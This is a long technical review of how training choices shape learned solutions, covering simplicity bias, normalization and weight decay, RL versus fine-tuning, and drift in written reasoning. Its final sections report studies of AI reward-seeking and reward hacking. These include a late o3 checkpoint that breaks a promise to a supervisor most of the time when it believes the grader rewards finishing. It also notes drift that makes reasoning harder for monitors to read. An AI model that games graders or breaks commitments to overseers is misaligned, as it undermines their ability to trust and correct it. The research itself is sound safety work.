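In a 2025 sequel, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched for better activation functions instead of choosing from a list. They represented each activation as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation, and an outer loop adjusted the activation to improve accuracy on held-out data.

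For image classification, the search gained almost nothing over ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, which developers already use. Learned activations did better on other tasks and produced more complex functions, including on a task that used the same images but required the network to output the class number as a quantity. On 16 tabular datasets, learned activations closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees. Across 22 arithmetic-like tasks, a single learned activation averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

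The researchers also tested shortcuts, using images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. During training, either half was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network used only the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. One learned activation shifted the network towards the photograph and another towards the digit. But with enough further training, the network relied mainly on the simpler features. A test of how an activation function affects shortcuts may therefore stop being valid if the developer trains for longer.

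These were small networks with a few layers, so the numbers don't transfer to language models. The results still count against a possible safety-case argument that standard components favour simple functions and that simple functions generalize. Developers arrived at these components largely by trial and error on tasks such as image classification, and nobody has shown that learning an intended goal resembles those tasks.

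### A measure that failed on larger models

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They first adapted the complexity measure from the 2025 sequel, which tracks how much a model's output varies as one image gradually turns into another. They then developed a measure in which they blend only the broad shapes or only the fine detail of two images, and divide the model's sensitivity to broad shapes by its sensitivity to fine detail. A higher ratio means a stronger simplicity bias.

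After fine-tuning, the older measure was almost the same for a convolutional network, ResNet-50 (0.31), and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16 (0.32), but the new ratio was 1.59 for the ResNet and 3.18 for the transformer. Making the ResNet's activations smoother raised the ratio to 2.42 and left the older measure at 0.31. A reviewer who relied on the older measure would have concluded that neither the architecture nor the activation function affected the bias.

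Fine-tuning could also reverse a comparison between two architectures. Chang and colleagues judged that the deeper ResNet-101 had a stronger simplicity bias than ResNet-50 after pretraining, but after fine-tuning on small photographs, its ratio was only 0.57.

Strengthening the bias with moderately smoother activations raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on the fine-tuning task and two shifted versions of it from 90.7% to 92.1%. But it lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 26.6% under one common attack, which makes tiny changes to an image to cause errors. The best setting also depended on the architecture. On wildlife photographs, the ResNets did best with a slightly stronger bias than usual and the transformer with a slightly weaker one.

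### What normalization does to weight size

A normalization layer changes what the size of the weights means, which affects both simplicity claims and optimizer settings. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by weights w, and a normalization layer then divides the result by its typical size. Doubling w doubles both the result and the number that divides it, so the output stays the same. The loss is then scale-invariant:

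$$L(cw)=L(w)\quad\text{for every } c>0$$

First, the norm of these weights no longer measures simplicity, because any function the layer can compute is available at any norm, however small. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) explains that weight decay therefore can't serve its original purpose of penalizing complexity here. The earlier result that AdamW minimizes the loss under a cap on the L∞ norm is equally uninformative for such a layer, because shrinking the weights brings any function under the cap.

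The second consequence concerns the gradient. If the weights are ten times larger, a change of a given size turns them through a tenth of the angle, so it changes the loss about a tenth as much. The gradient therefore shrinks as 1/‖w‖. Only the direction of w affects the output, and a step of a given size turns a longer vector less, which contributes another factor of 1/‖w‖. Under SGD, the effective learning rate is therefore

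$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

For example, with η = 0.1:

- If ‖w‖ = 1 and the gradient is 0.5, the step is 0.05 and turns the weights by about 0.05 radians.
- If ‖w‖ = 10, the gradient is 0.05, the step is 0.005 and the turn is about 0.0005 radians.

*Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) states that multiplying the starting weights by C is equivalent to dividing their learning rate by C². For example, making the weights ten times larger has slowed learning by a factor of 100.

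This rule probably explains part of what Das and colleagues saw when they varied the scale of the starting weights in a network with batch normalization. Their largest scale was 25 times their smallest, which makes the initial effective learning rate under SGD 625 times lower. Adam's steps hardly depend on gradient size, so its effective rate is only 25 times lower. That fits the much smaller effect of the starting scale under Adam.

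### How weight decay sets the learning rate

The gradient of a scale-invariant loss is perpendicular to the weights, so by Pythagoras's theorem each plain SGD step increases the weight norm. This lowers the effective learning rate even if η stays constant. Weight decay reduces the norm and raises the effective learning rate again. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) describes the same effect for weight-norm regularization in general.

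According to Kosson and colleagues, the two forces eventually balance, and the weights then turn by a steady angle at each step. For AdamW, this angle is about

$$\sqrt{2\eta\lambda\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}}$$

where λ is the weight-decay coefficient and β₁ sets how long Adam averages gradients. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, the weights turn by about 0.19 degrees per step. The size of the starting weights and of the gradients has dropped out. Doubling the weight decay has the same effect on the angle as doubling the learning rate, so a developer who changes only the weight decay has also changed how fast these layers learn.

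The balance may not be stable. Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, derived an exact rule for SGD with weight decay, in which the schedule enters through one number, B. When η and λ stay constant, it is

$$B=\frac{1}{(1-\eta\lambda)^2}$$

When the learning rate falls from one step to the next, B falls in roughly the same proportion. The effective learning rate can't rise if B is at most 1. If B is above 1, the effective learning rate rises unless the step turns the weights by at least about √(B − 1) radians. With a constant η of 0.1 and λ of 0.0005, B is about 1.0001 and the threshold is 0.01 radians, which matches Kosson and colleagues' formula for SGD without momentum.

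The two groups disagree about what happens near this angle. Kosson and colleagues assumed that random noise dominates the gradients, and their predictions held well in real networks. Amin and colleagues solved a simplified regression problem without noise and proved that small disturbances there grow, so the effective rate keeps rising and falling. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) proposes that normalization and weight decay together cause sudden spikes in the loss. In its experiments, weight decay shrank scale-invariant layers much more than an output layer that was not scale-invariant.

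The type and position of normalization determine which weights are scale-invariant. Batch normalization lets each neuron's weights be rescaled separately without affecting the output, whereas LayerNorm allows this only for a whole layer at once. Normalizing queries and keys, as DeepSeek-V4 does, should make the query and key matrices scale-invariant too. Adding such a layer changes the effective learning rate of those matrices even if η and λ stay the same. Comparing how far the weights rotate per step before and after the change is therefore safer than comparing η and λ.

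### Batch normalization favours a different margin

Normalization can also change which solution training approaches. Without it, gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the solution with the largest L2 margin. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models* that with batch normalization, gradient descent approaches a uniform-margin solution, where every training example has the same score for its correct label.

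Suppose the positive examples are (1, 0) and (3, 1), and the negative ones are their mirror images, (−1, 0) and (−3, −1).

| Direction of the weights | Scores of the two positive examples | L2 margin | Score for the new input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), without batch normalization | 1 and 3 | 1 | +1 |
| (1, −2), with batch normalization | 1 and 1 | 0.45 | −1 |

Both classifiers get all four training examples right but give the new input opposite labels. The uniform-margin solution satisfies the KKT conditions for maximizing the margin, although its L2 margin is less than half as large.

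Batch normalization also brings the classifier close to its limit much sooner. The unevenness of the margins shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, while a classifier without batch normalization approaches its limit only at the rate 1/log t. Cao and colleagues proved that in a simple convolutional network with one filter, the margin also becomes uniform across the patches of each image. They constructed two problems in which a classifier with this uniform margin is more accurate on new data than the one with the largest margin.

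The proof requires full-batch gradient descent, small starting weights, a small learning rate, and data for which a uniform margin is possible. The theorem is about batch normalization, which rescales a value using the whole batch. Language models mostly use LayerNorm or RMSNorm, which rescale each token's values separately, so the theorem is no reason to expect uniform margins in those models.

### The order in which networks learn statistics

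Networks learn simple statistics of their data before complex ones, and this tendency has survived large changes of architecture. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, measured complexity by the order of a statistic. For images, the first-order statistics are the average values of each pixel, and the second-order statistics describe how pairs of pixels vary together.

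Researchers edited images of one class to match the averages and pairwise statistics of another, and checked at many points in training which class the network predicted. They also generated artificial images that shared only those statistics with a real class. Early in training, the networks often classified images by these simple statistics. One convolutional network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics they matched, compared with 10% by chance. This tendency faded later in training. The pattern appeared in two convolutional designs and a vision transformer, at several sizes, and with both AdamW and SGD.

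For text, Belrose and colleagues proved that the equivalent statistics are the frequencies of n-grams, or sequences of n tokens. They tested language models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on text generated from n-gram frequencies alone. The models first became good at predicting text generated from single-token frequencies, and later at predicting text generated from token-pair frequencies.

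Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found a similar order with a different measure. They made copies of a text dataset, each keeping only the interactions among a limited number of tokens. A transformer trained to fill in missing words did about equally well on all the copies for roughly 20 passes over the data. After about 60 passes, it stopped improving on the simpler copies but kept improving on the more complex ones.

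Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) make the most direct comparison of language-model architectures, in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They trained a transformer, a state-space model (Mamba) and a modern recurrent network (RWKV) on the same text in the same order, with six random seeds each. They then compared the models' word probabilities with those from n-gram counts.

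| Study | Measure | Same measure across architectures? |
|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues, images | Response to images with matched statistics | Yes, for three image architectures |
| Belrose and colleagues, text | Loss on text generated from n-gram frequencies | One architecture; the statistics match those for images in theory |
| Rende and colleagues | Loss on copies with limited interactions | Two types of transformer; not comparable with the other studies |
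| Michaelov and colleagues | Correlation with n-gram probabilities | Yes, for a transformer, Mamba and RWKV |

All three architectures matched short n-grams first and longer ones later. From step 80 onwards, the correlation between any two models' word probabilities was at least 0.93, even across architectures. A correlation of 0.93 leaves about 14% of the variation unshared. The test used ordinary sentences, so the models could differ on unusual inputs. The Mamba and RWKV models were small, with 130 and 169 million parameters, and trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

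Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting text may itself be the main cause of this order. *Position* (2026) raises the related possibility that networks learn whatever patterns are most frequent in the data, and that frequent patterns in nature tend to be simple. Either would explain why the order survives a change of architecture, but neither would guarantee that it survives a change of data or training objective. *Position* also separates this order from the tendency to learn low-frequency functions first, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. These results therefore don't confirm that the components in *Neural Redshift* have the same effect in every architecture.

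The order in which a model learns patterns is also weak evidence about the finished model. Larger models move further from short n-grams as training continues. A model that learned simple statistics first could still end up learning a complex function.

None of these studies tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, or a hybrid of attention and state-space layers. A developer switching to either design could repeat the n-gram comparison using saved checkpoints and counts from the training text.

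## Moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning: how the preferred solutions change

Moving to reinforcement learning changes the training data, which a change of optimizer or architecture need not do. The model now produces its own training examples, so its current behavior affects what it learns next. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning therefore alters the starting model less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. If they are right, evidence about a pretrained model should be more likely to stay valid after reinforcement learning than after SFT. Experiments support this fairly well for tasks the model can already partly do, and less well for tasks that are new to it.

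### How the model's attempts become its training data

SFT raises the probability of each response a teacher supplies, however unlikely the model finds it, whereas reinforcement learning works only on responses the model itself produces. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two losses as

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}=-\mathbb E_{y\sim\text{teacher}}[\log\pi(y\mid x)],\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{RL}}=-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[A(x,y)\log\pi(y\mid x)]$$

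Here the policy π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current policy. The advantage A measures how much better a response scored than the model's other attempts at the same prompt. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the experiments below, samples a group of attempts and compares each reward with the group's average.

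A response can't earn a reward unless the model samples it. With 64 samples per prompt, a correct answer with probability 1 in 10 almost always appears at least once. One with probability 1 in 10,000 appears for only about 0.6% of prompts, so training will rarely reinforce it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could raise its probability from the first step if a teacher wrote the answer into the dataset.

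### The claim of RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues claim that when many policies would solve a new task, on-policy training prefers those close to the starting model. They measure closeness by KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where π₀ is the starting policy. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and grows when π often gives responses that π₀ considered unlikely.

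The study trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Its reinforcement learning had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. It trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. With reinforcement learning, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as the model learned. With SFT, gains on the new task came with substantial losses elsewhere, most sharply in mathematics.

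To find out what determines forgetting, the researchers trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even by naming any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that ability it lost. When they plotted this loss against KL divergence on the digit task, the results followed a single curve, whichever method they had used. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whereas measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

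They then used SFT to teach the small network labels that were always correct and otherwise as close as possible to its starting policy. The network forgot less this way than it did under reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. These two results are good evidence that, in this task, the learned distribution mattered more than the algorithm that produced it.

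The main weakness of this measure for a safety case is that it averages over ordinary prompts from the new task. If training changes a model on only one prompt in 10,000, and the divergence on that prompt is 5, the average is 0.0005, which would look like almost no change.

### Finding the closest policy

The theoretical argument assumes that each response earns a reward of either 1 or 0. Suppose one samples from the starting policy and keeps only the rewarded responses. They keep their original proportions, scaled up to fill the space that the wrong responses leave. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this gives the closest policy that is always right. For any always-right policy q,

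$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid\text{right}))-\log\pi_0(\text{right})$$

The last term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only if q keeps the original proportions among right answers.

For example, a model gives a wrong answer A with probability 0.6, and right answers B and C with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
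| Starting model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Closest always-right policy | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| SFT on a teacher who only writes B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| SFT on a teacher who only writes C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

The closest policy keeps the 3 to 1 ratio between B and C. Training on a teacher who always writes C moves the model much further, even though C is just as correct as B.

Shenfeld and colleagues describe policy-gradient training as repeating two steps. The first finds the always-right policy closest to the current one, and the second moves the model as close to that policy as it can get. Under certain conditions, repeating these steps leads to the closest always-right policy that the model can represent.

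Real training may not end there, for two reasons. The proof requires the set of representable policies to have a particular mathematical form (an exponential family), and the policies a neural network can represent generally don't, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. The proof also assumes that each round completes the second move, or nearly does, but a real gradient step goes only part of the way before the target changes.

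The second problem appears even in the example with three answers. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, give the exact policy-gradient update for a simple softmax model, which turns a score for each answer into a probability. If the three scores can vary freely, the score of answer a changes by

$$\Delta z_a=\eta\,\pi(a)\,(R(a)-\bar R)$$

where η is the step size, R(a) the reward and R̄ the average reward, which is 0.4 at the start. The first changes are −0.24η for A, +0.18η for B and +0.06η for C. B's score rises three times as fast as C's because the model tries B three times as often, so the 3 to 1 ratio immediately starts to grow. With very small steps, the model reaches 99% accuracy at about (0.01, 0.95, 0.04), and in the limit it gives only B. That policy has a KL of 1.20, which is closer than always writing C but isn't the closest.

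The difference could matter if B and C came from different motives that earn the same reward. The closest policy would keep both, but this update gradually removes the less common one. This would fit Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' finding that traits instilled beforehand largely determined the outcome.

The theorem and the forgetting curve also use KL divergence in opposite directions. The theorem is about minimizing KL(π‖π₀), while the curve uses KL(π₀‖π), which becomes infinite if the trained model gives zero probability to anything the starting model might have written. In the digit experiment both directions predicted forgetting well, at 93% and 96%, but a proof about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

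### On-policy data as the explanation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree that reinforcement learning forgets less, but they attribute this to on-policy data and doubt that distance from the starting model explains it. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, then measured the average drop in performance on other tasks, including two tests of how models handle harmful requests. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in percentage points. REINFORCE is an older algorithm that uses the reward without GRPO's comparison between attempts.

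| Training task | SFT: gain / loss elsewhere | REINFORCE: gain / loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain / loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzle | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but also forgot little, so GRPO's way of computing advantages doesn't explain the difference from SFT. Removing the penalty for KL divergence from the starting model made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with different experiments. In theirs, training only on the model's own correct responses preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers behaved like SFT.

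The two groups disagree about KL divergence. Across all their models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. In some comparisons, higher KL divergence came with less forgetting. For example, when a small Llama model learned general knowledge, SFT on its own earlier answers gave a KL divergence of 39.3 and a loss of 34.6 points on other tasks, while SFT on a stronger model's answers gave a KL divergence of 48.4 and a loss of 28.9 points.

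Chen and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own earlier answers caused severe forgetting. They sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model and trained on the correct ones. GRPO on the same task reached a KL of 4.1 and lost 0.3 points. By the argument above, the correct responses are samples from the closest always-right policy, so SFT should have left the model near its starting point. It probably didn't because five samples represent a distribution over long responses very poorly, and repeated training on them pulls the model towards those particular texts. This problem was much smaller in the digit task, which had only ten possible labels.

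When Chen and colleagues generated new responses at the start of each pass through the prompts, SFT reached comparable or better accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting. Slightly outdated data can therefore be enough to prevent most forgetting. A developer who changes how often the model generates new data should still retest this, because Shenfeld and colleagues didn't study reinforcement learning on data from older versions of the model.

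Chen and colleagues also simulated training with simple bell-shaped distributions. Reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than SFT when the starting policy had one peak, but less when it had separate peaks for the old and new tasks. Even with separate peaks, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new target was far from both.

Liang and colleagues propose a mechanism for forgetting under SFT. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but a teacher may prefer one of them. SFT copies that preference, whereas a reward for correctness treats all three alike. In their model, both methods move the meaning of the answer in the same direction for the same prompt and policy. SFT also shifts the model's style toward the teacher's, and under certain conditions this shift causes wrong answers on an earlier task that the model had mastered.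 Exact policy gradients avoid this if the model starts with no preference among styles, but in the worked example the update strengthens an existing preference.

### Reinforcement learning amplifies patterns from pretraining

Most studies of reinforcement learning start from models whose pretraining data are secret. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) instead pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text. Some mixtures included three collections of worked problems: TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, which give solutions as code in different formats, and OpenMathInstruct2, which gives them in ordinary language. Because the formats differed, the researchers could see which collection each of a model's answers resembled.

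Reinforcement learning on school mathematics quickly made the models write almost entirely in one format. A small model pretrained on all three collections switched mostly to TinyGSM's format within the first pass through the problems, which was also when its accuracy rose most. The chance that at least one of 64 attempts was right fell slightly by the end of training, a sign that the model's solutions had become less varied.

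Reinforcement learning usually moved models to the format that was most accurate at the start, but not always. With four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data, a small model initially wrote 62% of its answers in that format and 28% in TinyGSM's, and reinforcement learning moved it to TinyGSM's. With eight copies, the starting proportions were similar and TinyGSM's answers were still more accurate, but the model moved to OpenMathInstruct1's format and its accuracy fell. Measuring how common and successful each behaviour is before reinforcement learning is evidently not enough to predict which one will become dominant.

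Model size also changed which format reinforcement learning favoured. On the mixture where the small model ended up using TinyGSM's code, the 1-billion-parameter model moved to ordinary language, which was its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM's code when reinforcement learning began. Tests on a small model could therefore give a wrong prediction of which behaviour reinforcement learning will amplify in a larger one.

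These results support the idea that the options come from the starting model, but they fit the closest-policy claim less well. The closest policy would keep every format that had produced right answers, whereas these models mostly dropped all but one. The worked example explains how a common right answer can displace a rarer one, but not why the rarest format sometimes becomes dominant. A network uses the same weights for many answers, so a format that improves quickly during training may overtake one that was more common at the start.

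Making the KL penalty ten times stronger preserved some ordinary-language answers in the small model, at a similar final accuracy. Any claim about which behaviours survive should therefore specify the strength of this penalty. The algorithm matters too. GRPO also converged on one format, though less stably, while repeated SFT on correct answers, restarting from the original model each time, shifted the format only mildly.

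### Weight updates with one dominant direction

The change that training makes to a weight matrix can be split into simple components, each with its own strength:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each component responds to one pattern, vᵢ, in the layer's input and adds one pattern, uᵢ, to the layer's output. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the strongest component of each matrix's change, scaled it up to the size of the whole change, and added it to the starting model. On average, this recovered about 99% of the reasoning performance of the model trained with reinforcement learning. Models trained with SFT, or on another model's outputs, needed many more components, and their weights had changed 10 to 100 times as much as those of models trained with reinforcement learning.

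The strongest component also changed almost linearly during training, so Cai and colleagues could estimate the final update from early checkpoints. This made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. If other properties developed as steadily, an early test would be good evidence about the finished model.

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, give a reason to doubt that they do. They found that the strongest component holds only a small part of the update's total size, so it has to be scaled up to have much effect. When they removed the other components from four models trained only with RLVR, scores on a safety benchmark fell by 3.8 to 4.5 points in all four, and knowledge scores fell too. A fifth model's safety score rose, but its training had also included SFT.

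Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker components preserve abilities other than reasoning. However, one of their models scored 78.3 on the safety benchmark before reinforcement learning, when it had none of those components. It scored 77.4 afterwards and 73.2 with only the enlarged strongest component, so the enlargement may be partly responsible for the drop. Under either explanation, a test that tracks only the strongest component could predict reasoning well and miss a change in safety.

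Cai and colleagues found that one component dominates, but the others aren't necessarily zero. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and SFT both changed the weights along every available direction. They also traced an earlier report that reinforcement learning changes only a few weights to low-precision arithmetic, which rounded small changes away. With higher precision, this pattern disappeared and the models performed the same. One component also may not dominate when Muon is used for reinforcement learning, because Muon evens out its updates across directions.

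### Drift in the language of reasoning

Developers read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of dangerous plans. RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so nothing in the reward requires the reasoning to stay readable. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) defines language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, including both the reasoning and the answer. It proves that a model's expected reward can keep rising during RLVR while its language drifts without limit. Drift has an upper limit in SFT because the model has to stay within some distance of a fixed set of examples, which are themselves a fixed distance from human language.

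These theorems describe what each kind of training permits, so they don't contradict RL's Razor, which concerns the solutions that training prefers. The proof for RLVR constructs a sequence of models that become more accurate while their written reasoning becomes less and less human-like, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would follow that sequence. The limit for SFT could also be very high, and one SFT run could drift more than one RLVR run.

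Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift reduces the highest reward a model can reach. This doesn't prove that keeping reasoning readable reduces performance, because under their definition a model drifts infinitely far if it never gives a wrong answer that a person might give, even if all its reasoning is in plain English. They reply that if a model keeps human-like wrong reasoning and attaches right answers to it, the meaning of the reasoning has changed. That could happen on problems people can't solve, but the proof doesn't rule out correct reasoning in ordinary language. The practical evidence is more worrying, because DeepSeek found that discouraging its R1-Zero model from mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning made the text more readable but reduced performance.

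To test whether drift happens in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on school mathematics problems, five times with RLVR and five times with SFT for each model. They showed parts of the trained models' reasoning to other models, without the original question, and checked how often those models could predict the answer. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after SFT, even at similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

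Sullivan and Koller attribute this to how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve many of the problems but kept writing new questions after its answer, so much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve very few at the start and had to learn more. Sullivan and Koller think RL's Razor applies when the starting model already has a behaviour that training can strengthen. When it doesn't, training has to search further from the starting model, and new language can appear along with new skills.

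This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one dataset and on a comparison between model families that differ in many other ways. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and their reasoning never became as unreadable as that of some much larger models. However, developers do use reinforcement learning to teach frontier models difficult new tasks, and the readability of the starting model's reasoning is least reliable as evidence under those conditions.

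Drift also depended on the training run. Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR from different random seeds were less able to follow each other's reasoning than SFT models were. This is a form of path dependence, so a monitoring system that works on the reasoning from one run could do worse on another run of the same recipe.

### When random rewards seemed to work

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen models improved on standard mathematics benchmarks even when trained by reinforcement learning with random or incorrect rewards. The same training did little for Llama. The Qwen gains were surprising because a reward that doesn't depend on the answer gives the policy gradient no direction on average. If the gains were real, they would suggest that reinforcement learning has a strong bias towards good reasoning, almost regardless of what developers reward.

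Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the difference between the two families and traced it to data contamination, meaning that test problems had appeared in the pretraining data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark. It completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and its continuation contained the right answer for 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, neither model completed any problem exactly.

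Part of Qwen's apparent improvement was recovery from the standard chat format, which had lowered the base model's score. Reinforcement learning brought it back to roughly the level the model reached without that format, so random rewards could raise the score without teaching the model any mathematics.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. The new problems were long calculations and differed from MATH-500 in more than novelty, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of contamination. But together with the word-for-word completions, it makes contamination the best explanation.

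The original finding depended on one model family's pretraining data, so it would have been misleading evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Evidence that reinforcement learning encourages or discourages reward-seeking could have the same problem. Wu and colleagues recommend testing such findings on uncontaminated problems and, where possible, on several model families.

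## Safety-relevant tendencies measured across training stages and pipelines

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported that reward-seeking in a large language model increased during one of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning runs. In December, a researcher repeated the measurement on an open model from another developer and didn't find an increase. Other studies have traced evaluation awareness, blackmail and broader misalignment to particular parts of training, and no single stage accounts for all of them.

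### Measuring the grader gap

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. Either can occur without the other. In a well-known example of hacking, an agent in a boat game scored well by spinning in circles, although it had no concept of a reward. A reward-seeking coding model might consider hardcoding the answers to its tests but solve the problem properly because it predicts that a grader would catch the hardcoding. Its code could be identical to that of a model aiming only to do the task.

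Models that seek reward can produce the same outputs as models that don't. To distinguish them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their grader and checked whether the models' behaviour changed accordingly, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been unreliable because capable models can recognize such a statement as a test. One model decided to side with users, reasoning that graders would reward it for doing so.

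The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning instead. They continued training the model on invented articles, memos and transcripts that all assumed a false claim, for example that OpenAI's automatic code grader scores list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) higher than `for` loops. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so the model could not copy a described behaviour.

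Teaching a model a single new belief was not enough to show what it cared about. In early experiments, the researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that EU law prefers comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

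To prevent this, the researchers set the grader against a second authority. They taught one copy of the model that the grader prefers a feature f and the other authority prefers its opposite, and they taught a second copy the reverse. The grader gap is

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where G is the grader, D the other authority, and R the share of outputs with feature f. If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the other authority has a negative gap.

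Some results use log-odds instead of percentages because a rate near 0% or 100% can't get much closer to that limit. A rise from 1% to 10% and a rise from 50% to 59% are both nine percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by 11 and the second by about 1.4.

The researchers used about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, to teach each belief, and each copy of the model learned two beliefs in a single pass. Besides comprehensions, the coding choices were single or double quotation marks and two styles of error handling. These are matters of taste, so there is little independent reason for a model to favor either option. The authorities opposing the grader were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which served as a control because it should matter little to a coding model.

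### How the gap changed during the o3 run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints from a capabilities training run of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap trended upwards from early to late checkpoints, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had just become more responsive to any authority in the documents, those gaps should have grown too.

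The researchers also tested honesty, because quotation marks have no bearing on safety. In one coding task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then discovers that it can't finish without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts per condition. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

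| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The documents account for little of the 87%, because the late checkpoint already broke its promise at nearly that rate before it saw any of them. The opposite belief, that the grader rewards honesty, lowered the rate to 9%. So the late checkpoint could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed about the grader.

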